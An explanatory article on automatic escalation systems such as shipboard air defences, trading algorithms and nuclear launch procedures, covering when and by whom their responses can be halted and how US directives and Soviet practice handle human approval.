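# Automatic escalation systems and who can halt them

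## What an automatic escalation system is and where it can be stopped

An automatic escalation system moves to a stronger response when its own sensors or rules trigger one, without a new human order for each step. Examples include a ship's gun that fires by itself on an incoming missile and a trading program that sells more shares the further the price falls. Some arrangements for nuclear retaliation come close, because they ready a launch so quickly that leaders have only minutes to intervene. Militaries and trading firms built these systems because events can move faster than people can react, but the same speed makes a mistaken response hard to halt. Halting a response means stopping it after it has started but before it does something irreversible.

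The idea of escalation comes from Cold War strategy. Herman Kahn pictured a conflict as a ladder, with minor disagreement on the lowest rung and all-out war near the top. Richard Smoke, another strategist of the period, cared less about the size of an act. He held that a side escalates when it crosses a limit that both sides had recognised, according to an article on The Forge, an Australian defence website. By that definition, one missile from an automated battery can escalate a crisis more than a month of troop movements. In markets, the term is used more loosely to mean only that a program's orders grow or multiply in response to a price move.

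### Advising and acting

A machine that only advises people is not an automatic escalation system. An early-warning computer may report a missile launch and a planning program may rank possible responses, but no weapon moves until a person orders it. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) describes American plans of this kind for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to monitor, command and restrain its nuclear weapons. Algorithms would assess the enemy's actions and narrow down the responses, while people might keep the final authority to launch.

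Two commentators whom Klare quotes, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, went further and suggested that the United States might need a system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the reply and direct the forces. That would be an automatic escalation system in the full sense. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, read the proposal and rejected it outright.

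If nobody acts, an automatic system escalates and a system that only advises does not. This test is less reliable when people are under stress, because they tend to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Klare worries that a president with minutes to decide might simply take the computer's advice to retaliate. The president would have formally approved the decision, but that approval would add little. The Soviet Perimeter system is also near the border between the two types, since by Klare's account it would alert launch officers and leave the final step to them.

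### One response, stage by stage

A warship's air defences can run in automatic mode. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists the tasks in an engagement, including acquiring and tracking a target, aiming, choosing when to fire, homing and detonation. Five stages matter for halting an engagement.

In the **detect** stage, the radar picks up an object. The captain can still take the system out of automatic mode, or could have left it off that morning. Halting is least disruptive at this stage because the crew hasn't committed to any action.

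In the **classification** stage, software compares the object's speed, height, course and identification signal with stored criteria and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. An operator with information the software lacks, such as a radio call from the pilot, can change the label. If nobody corrects a wrong label, every later stage uses it.

**Decide.** The system checks the hostile track against rules for opening fire. People wrote those rules, perhaps years earlier and with other situations in mind. Some systems then stop and wait for approval, while others continue unless the operator intervenes.

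**Act.** Once the weapon leaves the ship, whether anyone can call it back depends on the weapon. Scharre and Horowitz note that controllers can retarget the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile in flight through a communications link, whereas no one can recall a "fire and forget" missile. Operators can therefore stop some weapons only before launch, and others until close to impact.

The shot **triggers further steps** when the other side reacts, and its automatic systems may react before its people do. The ship's crew can turn off their own gun but can't turn off the enemy's systems. They also may not be able to persuade the enemy that the shot was a mistake, because, as the article on The Forge argues, an opponent in a tense moment is likely to take a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

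That article also recounts an exchange over Syria in February 2018. Israel shot down an Iranian drone and bombed the base it had come from, Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention eventually calmed the exchange. The episode illustrates how the power to halt escalation, which lies with an operator or a captain in the first four stages, may lie with a foreign government by the fifth and last. It does not prove what machines would do, because leaders and commanders chose the main steps.

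### What a halt needs

Halting an automatic escalation system requires four things. Someone has to notice that the response is wrong. That person, or someone they can reach, needs the authority to halt it, meaning a recognised right to give the order. They also need the means, a working switch, signal or procedure that carries out the order, and enough time. If any of the four is missing, the halt fails, and the failure looks quite different depending on which one is missing.

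In 1972, the autopilot on Eastern Airlines Flight 401 began a slow descent. The crew had the authority, means and time to stop it, but they were focused on a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice. The aircraft hit the Florida Everglades and 101 people died. The article on The Forge uses the crash to argue that automation turns people from controllers into monitors, who are bad at spotting rare errors.

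Stopping an automatic escalation system requires both the authority and the technical means, and someone may have only one of them. A company that supplies an AI model to a military may be technically able to switch it off but lack the authority. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, bars vendors from disabling such models without approval. A president who has launched a ballistic missile by mistake has the authority to recall it but no way to do so, because the missile can't be called back by any signal.

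Distance also affects how a supervisor can stop the system. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the supervisors of today's ship and base defences stand next to the equipment, so they can override it by hand if the software fails or an enemy hacks it. A supervisor on another continent depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

American rules cover much of this list. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to give operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions off. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of that directive within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a draft defence bill, which a Senate committee finished in June 2026, calls for human supervision, adequate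 monitoring data, methods to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. These provisions cover in some detail how operators notice a problem and the means they have to stop it, but time is harder to write into a rule. The Department of Defense comes closest by defining a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but this doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable or how many seconds the operators get.

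### The time condition

The requirement about time can be put as an inequality:

*n + j + s < T*

Here *n* is the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, *j* the time to judge that the response should stop, and *s* the time to send the order and have it take effect. *T* is the time from the error until the act becomes irreversible. If *n* + *j* + *s* is larger than *T*, the switch can't stop that act in time, however well it works.

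Designers can make *T* as long as they like by having the machine wait for permission. But when a defence has to fire before a missile lands, the missile's arrival time limits how long people can spend questioning whether the attack is real.

An **intercontinental missile warning** leaves the most time to halt escalation. Klare estimates that leaders have up to 30 minutes to check a warning and consider a reply. Suppose that officers need twelve minutes to establish that a warning is false and three more to tell the leadership. They would finish in fifteen minutes, soon enough to stop a launch. They would be too late with the newer missiles Klare describes, which are built to hit targets such as radars and command posts after as little as five minutes of flight. Both deadlines apply only to a state that plans to launch on warning, meaning that it would fire its nuclear missiles on sensor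 evidence before any warhead has exploded. Leaders who are prepared to wait out a first strike can take longer, provided that they and their forces survive it.

The supervisor of a **ship's close-in defence** has only seconds to stop it from firing. Scharre and Horowitz consider it physically impossible for a person to approve each shot and still defend the ship effectively, and simple arithmetic supports them. A missile flying at the speed of sound, roughly 340 metres per second at sea level, arrives about 29 seconds after radar first detects it 10 kilometres away. If the gun has to open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres out, the supervisor has less than 24 seconds to realise that the "missile" is something else and halt the system. At five times the speed of sound, where the hypersonic range begins, the supervisor has less than five seconds. The available time could be even shorter,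 because a system in automatic mode may fire as soon as a track fits its rules.

The condition applies to each shot separately. Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors may be too late to prevent the first wrong engagement, but they can shut the system down before it makes more. How much this helps depends on what the first shot hits.

A person cannot react fast enough to stop a trading program's first orders. The program can send an order in a thousandth of a second or less, while a person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a key when a light comes on. At a thousand orders a second, the program sends 200 before the quickest trader can react, and 30,000 if the trader takes half a minute to work out what is happening. Each order is hard to undo once it has been matched with someone else's. The trader can still limit the loss with a kill switch, which cancels the firm's open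 orders and blocks new ones. Preventing the first bad trades requires another automatic system, which is one reason exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that pause trading automatically when prices move past a set limit.

### Who acts, and what happens when the link fails

With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot take the step until a person approves it. A cash machine, for example, pays out nothing until the customer confirms the amount. With a *human on the loop*, the machine takes the step unless a person stops it, as cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes. Scharre and Horowitz add a category for weapons with the human *out of the loop*, such as the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and attacks what it finds without its operators knowing the specific target.

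The Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" corresponds roughly to in the loop, and "operator-supervised" to on the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which warns that people constantly confuse these terms. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the common belief that American policy requires a human in the loop is a myth.

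Part of the confusion over whether a human is "in the loop" comes from where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. A human is in the loop when the pilot decides to launch, but not during the last part of the flight, when the missile guides itself to the target. The label therefore means little unless the stage is specified.

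The hardware also doesn't determine whether a person must approve each target. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator makes the final decision on each target. If only procedure requires that approval, a change of orders can remove it without changing how the drone looks from outside.

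A *fail-safe* system takes no action when it has a fault or loses its connection. The standard example is the train driver's dead man's switch. The driver has to keep pressure on a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. But near Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a train driver died of a heart attack and the weight of the driver's body held the pedal down. Many modern trains therefore also require the driver to respond regularly, and brake if the driver doesn't.

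A *fail-deadly* system, by contrast, acts when an expected signal stops arriving. An everyday example is a program that sends a stored message if its owner has not logged in for a week. In nuclear strategy, the term covers arrangements in which the loss of leaders or communications leads to retaliation. The engineering is much the same in both cases, and the designer only has to choose what the silence triggers.

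That choice matters a good deal for a human on the loop. If the link between supervisor and weapon fails, a weapon that acts unless someone objects will keep acting, and the supervisor can no longer stop it. A Department of Defense directive addresses part of this problem by requiring a weapon to break off an engagement or request further operator input if it cannot finish within the time and area its commanders intended.

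### Where the views part

People disagree about who should be able to halt such systems. Some think a person must approve every irreversible step, so that the machine waits whenever nobody is sure. Others would let the machine act first, provided that a person can stop it. Those who doubt that people are quick enough want an automatic halt controlled by an outside body, like the halts an exchange imposes on its traders. Some strategists think no one should be able to halt nuclear retaliation, because an enemy who could block it might be tempted to strike.

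Much of the disagreement depends on five factual questions. Do people catch false warnings of attack, as a Soviet officer did in 1983? Do operators who have a stop button use it in time? Do automatic halts calm events or make them worse? Can anyone stop two opposing systems that are reacting to each other before they cause a "flash war", in which escalation is too fast for people on either side to control? And when a government promises to keep a person in control, can anyone else check that it does?

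## The view that a person must approve every irreversible step

People who hold this view accept advice from machines but want a person to approve any irreversible step. In nuclear strategy, that step is the launch of a ballistic missile, and the view has official support. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call "a valuable first step". In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball warns that AI in nuclear operations will probably make miscalculation more likely, because people will lose effective control over the decisions.

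The International Committee of the Red Cross shares much of the reasoning behind this view but does not require a person to approve every irreversible step. In 2021 it published a position asking states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it asked for limits on targets, area and duration, and for supervision close enough that people can step in. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could meet those conditions without anyone approving each shot.

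### Why approval should come first

The argument from irreversibility goes back to the first long-range missiles. Around 1960 a planning board of the US National Security Council compared them with bombers, which can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, the board doubted that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone. President Reagan's nuclear directive later required the United States to be ready to launch its "recallable bomber forces" on warning, but not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". Test missiles carry a device that destroys them on command, but militaries keep it off armed missiles, largely because an enemy who learned the signal could cancel the whole retaliation.

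A little arithmetic shows how sure leaders would have to be. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *A* the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real, and *B* the harm from launching when there is no attack. Launching at once does less expected harm than waiting only if

*pA > (1 − p)B*, which is the same as *p > B / (A + B)*.

A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, while a mistaken wait would lose the weapons that the first strike destroys. The mistaken launch is therefore much worse, provided that enough weapons survive to retaliate. If it is nine times as bad, leaders need to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is under way before they launch, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than 99 per cent sure.

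A computer could apply that formula too, so a high threshold doesn't by itself require a human. The case for a person depends on how one estimates *p*. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, accepts that AI may be good at detecting launches, but argues that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the system may lack. Sensors can detect that one missile has left a submarine, but not whether the crew has mutinied or the other government is calling to explain an accident. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

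A programmer could also write that exception into a rule, but only for cases someone had thought of. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had rejected the proposal for an automated American response, spoke about this on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he draws the lesson that reasonable assumptions can "prove terribly wrong", and that for some nuclear failures "there may not be a second chance".

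Approval also makes someone answerable. The Red Cross argues that the laws of war place duties on people, who can't hand them over to a machine. US law runs the chain of command from the president to the secretary of defense and on to the combatant commands. The admiral nominated to lead US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, endorsed that arrangement in October 2025 in his written answers to the Senate, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He added that any recommendation to use strategic forces would have to comply with the law of armed conflict. Voters can remove a president and a court can try an officer. This argument is stronger for a mistaken drone strike than for a nuclear launch, after which few courts or voters may be left. With nuclear weapons, being answerable has to affect the decision beforehand, by making the person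 who decides think about the consequences.

### The American chain

American procedure puts people at several points between the warning sensors and an American launch. Satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, and radars then track it. Agahi describes the warning network as semi-automated, with software detecting and following possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, is responsible for warning, and US Space Command manages the sensors.

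If the officers on duty can't dismiss the alarm, they call a conference that brings in senior commanders and, if the threat still looks real, the president. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, told a senator in 1961 that officials would assess the warning, convene an emergency conference of the president and other national leaders, and send an order to the commanders. He thought fifteen minutes was enough for all of this and for launching every bomber on alert and some of the missiles.

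Only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to agree. The president uses a code on a card they carry to prove their identity to the Pentagon's command centre, which sends the order to the forces. For a Minuteman, the American land-based missile, the order goes to two officers in an underground capsule. They check its codes against sealed ones in their safe and then turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn alone. Normally a second crew in another capsule has to do the same before the missiles launch.

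These steps make it very hard for a faulty computer or a rogue officer to start a war. They protect much less against a mistaken president, because the crews check that an order is authentic but don't judge whether it is wise. Safeguards that exist on paper must also be built into the hardware. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the secretary of the Air Force assured President Kennedy that special safety conditions would make the newly installed Minuteman missiles take hours to launch. According to the National Security Archive, they could have been launched immediately.

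### The Soviet chain

The Soviet Union built human approval into its equipment in another way. In Podvig's account, its nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in normal peacetime conditions. Leaders first had to issue what Podvig calls a *preliminary command*, which connected the channels that a launch order would travel through. Under a suspected attack the chain ran as follows:

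1. The early-warning system raised an alarm and graded it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Lower command centres probably had to evaluate the alarm, though the system may have passed the gravest ones upwards automatically.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff set up a conference call over a dedicated secure network. It probably had to include the general secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff.
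3. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from their terminals, the "nuclear suitcases".
4. The General Staff then waited for positive confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders issue a launch order, and they could still decide against it.

Leaders could issue the preliminary command on a doubtful alarm without committing themselves to war, because it did not order a launch. The United States could similarly send up its bombers and decide later whether to attack. The preliminary command still carried some risk, because it authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the central command post.

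The designers also worried about unauthorised launches, and aimed to make one about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes one way the system could have enforced this. A launch order could go out only after a "missile attack" signal, so to strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would both have had to order staff to generate that signal by hand.

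The evidence for the Soviet system is thinner than for the American chain, because it comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The 2001 chapter counted launch on warning among the main Soviet options, but Podvig now holds that the Soviet Union considered it and chose to wait. His newer account draws on interviews with Gennady Khromov, an official who worked on Soviet strategic programmes for decades.

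### The objection that there is no time

The deadline for approval is tightest under launch on warning. By the 1970s, satellites could give the United States nearly 30 minutes' notice of a Soviet attack with intercontinental missiles. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That left at most 23 minutes for everything up to the decision. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes for transmitting and executing the order, which would have left 15 for everything else. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a critic of the practice, thought the company was mistaken and that crews needed three minutes at most.

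A submarine attack could leave too little time for a person to decide. In 1981 a Pentagon report considered Soviet submarines firing at American command centres, with the attack arriving 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. It found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time.

The reason for accepting such a deadline is deterrence. An enemy knows where missile silos are and may hope to destroy them in a first strike, but gains little by hitting empty ones. Harold Brown, later President Carter's secretary of defense, argued in the early 1970s that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive". From October 1979, the American war plan included an option to launch Minutemen after warning but before the first impact. In the 1980s, planners expanded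 the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

By then, government officials had been objecting to launch on warning for two decades. McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning under President Kennedy, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half the initial alerts from one type of radar were false, and that the new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator who worried more than most about Soviet missiles, said the practice would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. William Odom, a White House military adviser, wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough". He added that the planned strike would mostly hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

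A 1978 Pentagon study said that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Approval is required so that a person can exercise judgement, and a few minutes leaves little time for that.

The deterrence argument is also weaker than it seems, because if uncertainty deters the enemy, a state can keep the ability to launch quickly and still intend to wait. RAND's analysts recommended developing the ability for its deterrent value but argued against a commitment to use it. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator in 1970, conceded that Soviet uncertainty might deter, but thought it more dangerous to let Moscow misread American policy. George W. Bush warned as a candidate of "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", and Barack Obama wanted the practice to play a smaller part in planning, but neither ended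 it.

### Choosing to wait

The Soviet Union shows that a nuclear power can plan differently. In the late 1960s a high-level commission settled a dispute between missile designers by recommending that Soviet forces absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. This required hardened silos, missiles with several warheads each and communications that could survive an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the earlier formula, surviving weapons keep *A* small, so leaders lose less by waiting for certainty.

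Caution was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders useful warning time, and American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm it. When it moved towards a faster response in the early 1980s, it hardened its missiles so that they could launch during an attack, but according to Podvig the order still had to wait for nuclear explosions. A country whose arsenal is small or kept in a few known places could not do the same cheaply. Time pressure therefore depends partly on choice and partly on money and geography. For the United States, which has submarines at sea, much of it is a choice.

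*De-alerting* also gives leaders more time, by making missiles physically slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads separately. The Soviet Union did this with its early ballistic missiles. A special directorate held the warheads and would have had to bring them out and fit them before a launch. A force in that condition cannot launch within minutes of a false alarm, even if a hurried leader orders it to.

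The main argument against de-alerting is that in a crisis, once one side starts to put warheads back, the other may conclude that an attack is coming and hurry to do the same. The 2001 chapter makes a similar point about raising alert levels, which an opponent can read as readiness to use strategic weapons. De-alerting therefore works best when both sides do it, can check on each other and have enough hidden weapons that neither gains by finishing rearmament first.

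Russia's published doctrine has moved the other way. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to attack it or its allies. In 2024 it added reliable data on a massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. Both versions allow launch on warning, but the 2024 version extends it to weapons that usually fly more slowly than ballistic missiles. Their lower speed leaves more time to check a warning, but they often carry conventional explosives, which makes the warning harder to interpret.

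Experts disagree about how far practice has followed the doctrine. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved, and the National Security Archive reads remarks by President Putin in 2018 as strong evidence of such a posture. Podvig replies that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. He expects the basic procedure to be the same because the geography that led Soviet planners to wait has not changed. The doctrine does establish that Russia claims the option to launch on warning, and American planners can no longer count on Russia to wait.

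### Approval when machines shape the picture

Even with plenty of time, a person's approval may mean little if software has selected and interpreted everything that person sees. Shanahan thinks the gravest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, even if no system ever holds launch authority. The general considers "epistemic capture" distinct from automation bias and more insidious. A president could follow every step of the American procedure and still be choosing among options ranked by a model, based on a model's description of the threat.

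The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to if leaders rely on AI assessments or if AI has sped up events so much that people need it to keep pace. AI can have this effect from outside the nuclear system, through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. Agahi cites an example from conventional war, the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to identify targets. Agahi thinks the strike shows the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

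AI could also give the approver better information. Agahi describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks, and proposals to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles or to detect a failing sensor. An officer with those tools might dismiss a false alarm sooner, without involving the president. Keeping AI out of warning systems altogether would give up that benefit and would not address the use of AI in ordinary intelligence reports.

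In the United States in 2026, AI is more established in the work that supports nuclear command than in the launch decision itself. According to Kimball's speech, the head of Strategic Command said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret vast streams of data. Scharre and Depp judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though they mentioned progress in cybersecurity for nuclear command networks. Both accounts can be true, since Strategic Command can depend on AI to interpret its data while the Pentagon's larger AI projects serve other purposes.

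Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon wants AI to make sense of confusing incoming data. A Ukrainian report on the same project, InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), gives the specifications. The system is to combine radar, satellite images, live video and secret intelligence into one constantly updated picture, and issue warnings with a stated level of confidence. New data should appear in the results within five seconds, and ideally within two. The system is to serve human analysts but also pass data directly to automated command systems. The project is for air and missile defence, not nuclear launch, though a president deciding whether an attack is real would want to see much the same data.

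People who hold this view have begun to ask for more than final human approval. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent reviews of where AI has entered its systems and how it could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. The old Soviet procedure of waiting for confirmed nuclear explosions was itself a safeguard, because it gave leaders evidence that didn't depend on a model's reading of a radar track. Leaders who launch on warning may have only the machine's assessment when they decide.

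## The view that machines may act while a person can stop them

A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to decide, compared with minutes for a president under launch on warning. Navies, air-defence forces and defence ministries have mostly concluded that when time is this short, a machine may fire without waiting for approval, provided that a person can stop it. They have applied this mainly to defence against objects such as missiles, rockets and drones.

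In January 2024, a cruise missile fired by the Houthis in Yemen came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's last-resort gun, a Phalanx, shot it down. A missile traveling at the speed of sound covers a mile in less than five seconds.

The number of missiles matters as well as their speed. An officer who needs five seconds to check and approve each target could approve only four in the 24 seconds of the earlier ship's-gun example, so an attacker would fire six to exceed that limit.

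The other half of the case is that a mistaken defensive shot usually does less harm than a mistaken strike. The threshold from the nuclear case, *B / (A + B)*, applies here too. Here *A* is the extra harm from waiting to fire, and *B* is the harm from a mistaken shot. *A* is very large for a destroyer with 300 people aboard, while *B* is the price of some ammunition if the object is a decoy. If *B* is a hundredth of *A*, the crew should fire even if they think an attack is only 1 per cent likely.

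If the object might be an airliner with 300 passengers, *A* and *B* are about equal and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The argument for automatic fire is therefore strong on the open ocean but much weaker under a civilian air route, such as the one over the Strait of Hormuz where the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### From manual to automatic

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its missiles and guns. Its crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate:

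| Aegis mode | What the system does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Chooses the target and orders the engagement |
| Semi-automatic | Prepares a shot at certain tracks | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Handles more of the engagement | Still has to act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets preset criteria | Can intervene to stop it |

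Only Auto-Special lets the system fire on its own while a person can stop it. Despite its name, Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon) still requires a person to act before it fires.

Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence system, offers a similar choice, and crews have commonly set it according to the target. Against aircraft they use a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer recommends an engagement and an operator approves it. Ballistic missiles arrive much faster, so crews have often let the system launch by itself against them. A missile detected 100 kilometres away and approaching at 1.5 kilometres per second lands in 67 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it.

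Phalanx is the most automatic of the three systems because it is the last to fire. It combines a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars. In automatic mode it searches for a target, assesses whether the object threatens the ship, aims, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second, so if an operator takes one second to stop a mistaken burst, the gun will already have fired as many as 75 rounds.

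### Decisions made before the attack

In automatic mode, a person has already decided what to shoot at. Aegis crews enter these decisions as *doctrine statements*, which are rules for how the system handles tracks of a certain kind. A simple one might cover any object that approaches from the east, flies below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, and sends no friendly identification signal. The captain approves the statements, and the crew chooses when to activate them. A captain who activates one has in effect decided in advance how the system will treat every object that fits it until someone turns it off.

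Commanders further up the chain also set limits in advance. American and allied air defenders use three levels of permission. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under *weapons hold*, only in self-defence or on a formal order. So if a transport plane's identification transponder fails, crews may fire at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight, even though the radar picture is the same.

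Much of the human judgement in a supervised defence therefore comes before the first missile appears. The crew can think about the rules without a deadline, test them against recorded air traffic and consult lawyers. But they have to guess what will be in the sky later, and the rules stay in force even after that guess proves wrong. A good captain reviews them whenever the ship enters different waters or the political situation changes.

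### Holding fire and breaking off

The operator's screen shows a symbol for each object the radar is following, with its speed, height, course and assigned identity. A Patriot operator also gets a list of targets waiting for engagement, with the time remaining until the last launch that could still succeed, so a supervisor with doubts can see how long they can delay. The symbol gives little help in deciding whether the assigned identity is right, because a friendly jet that the software has classified as a missile appears on the screen as a missile.

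Operators can stop an engagement in several ways, and American air-defence orders distinguish between them:

- *Cease fire* stops further shots at a target, but missiles already in the air continue towards it.
- *Hold fire* is the emergency order. It stops the firing and also tells the crew to destroy any missiles in flight.

An operator who gives the wrong command may stop the next launch but let a missile already in flight hit its target. Even *hold fire*, which is meant to stop missiles in flight, works only if the missile can still receive a signal and hasn't arrived. Nobody can recall shells once a gun has fired them, so a Phalanx operator can only stop the rounds still in the magazine.

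Aegis ships also have a physical key that must be inserted and turned before any missile can launch. Removing it disables the weapons in hardware, whatever the software is doing. This protects the crew from a computer fault, but the ship cannot defend itself until someone puts the key back.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The revision kept this wording, as Scharre (2023) shows in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated copy of the directive. Scharre led the group that drafted the original.

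The standard applies to commanders as well as operators, so a captain's choice of mode and rules can satisfy it even if nobody looks at the individual target. It also leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that called it "a flexible term" because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive doesn't define an appropriate level or specify who decides.

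Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human is "always in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision didn't add it.

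Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risk to anything that isn't a target and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second, they want evidence that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

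Ship and base defences skip this senior review if operators supervise the system, it chooses only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and it defends an installation or platform with people on it against attacks that are "time-critical" or large enough to saturate the defence. Phalanx is a clear example. The exemption covers only that review, so the rules on human judgement, testing and legal review still apply. Commanders also can't move an exempt system to a different kind of use without going back for approval.

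The Pentagon's 2012 directive allowed supervised defences to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans", while the 2023 version permits materiel targets. Under either wording, a crewed aircraft counts as equipment, even though there are people inside. The moral argument for these defences relies on the difference between shooting at a missile and shooting at people, but the exemption doesn't distinguish a missile from a piloted jet.

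Besides requiring a weapon to break off or ask for input when it can't keep to its limits, the directive requires that operators supervising a weapon be able to end an engagement when the weapon itself has failed, so the stop button can't depend entirely on the faulty software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

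The 2012 text barred an uncrewed platform with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 text omits this safeguard and relies on the general duty to stay within the commander's intentions. A commander could intend a drone to keep fighting after its link fails, so the newer rule is less clearly fail-safe.

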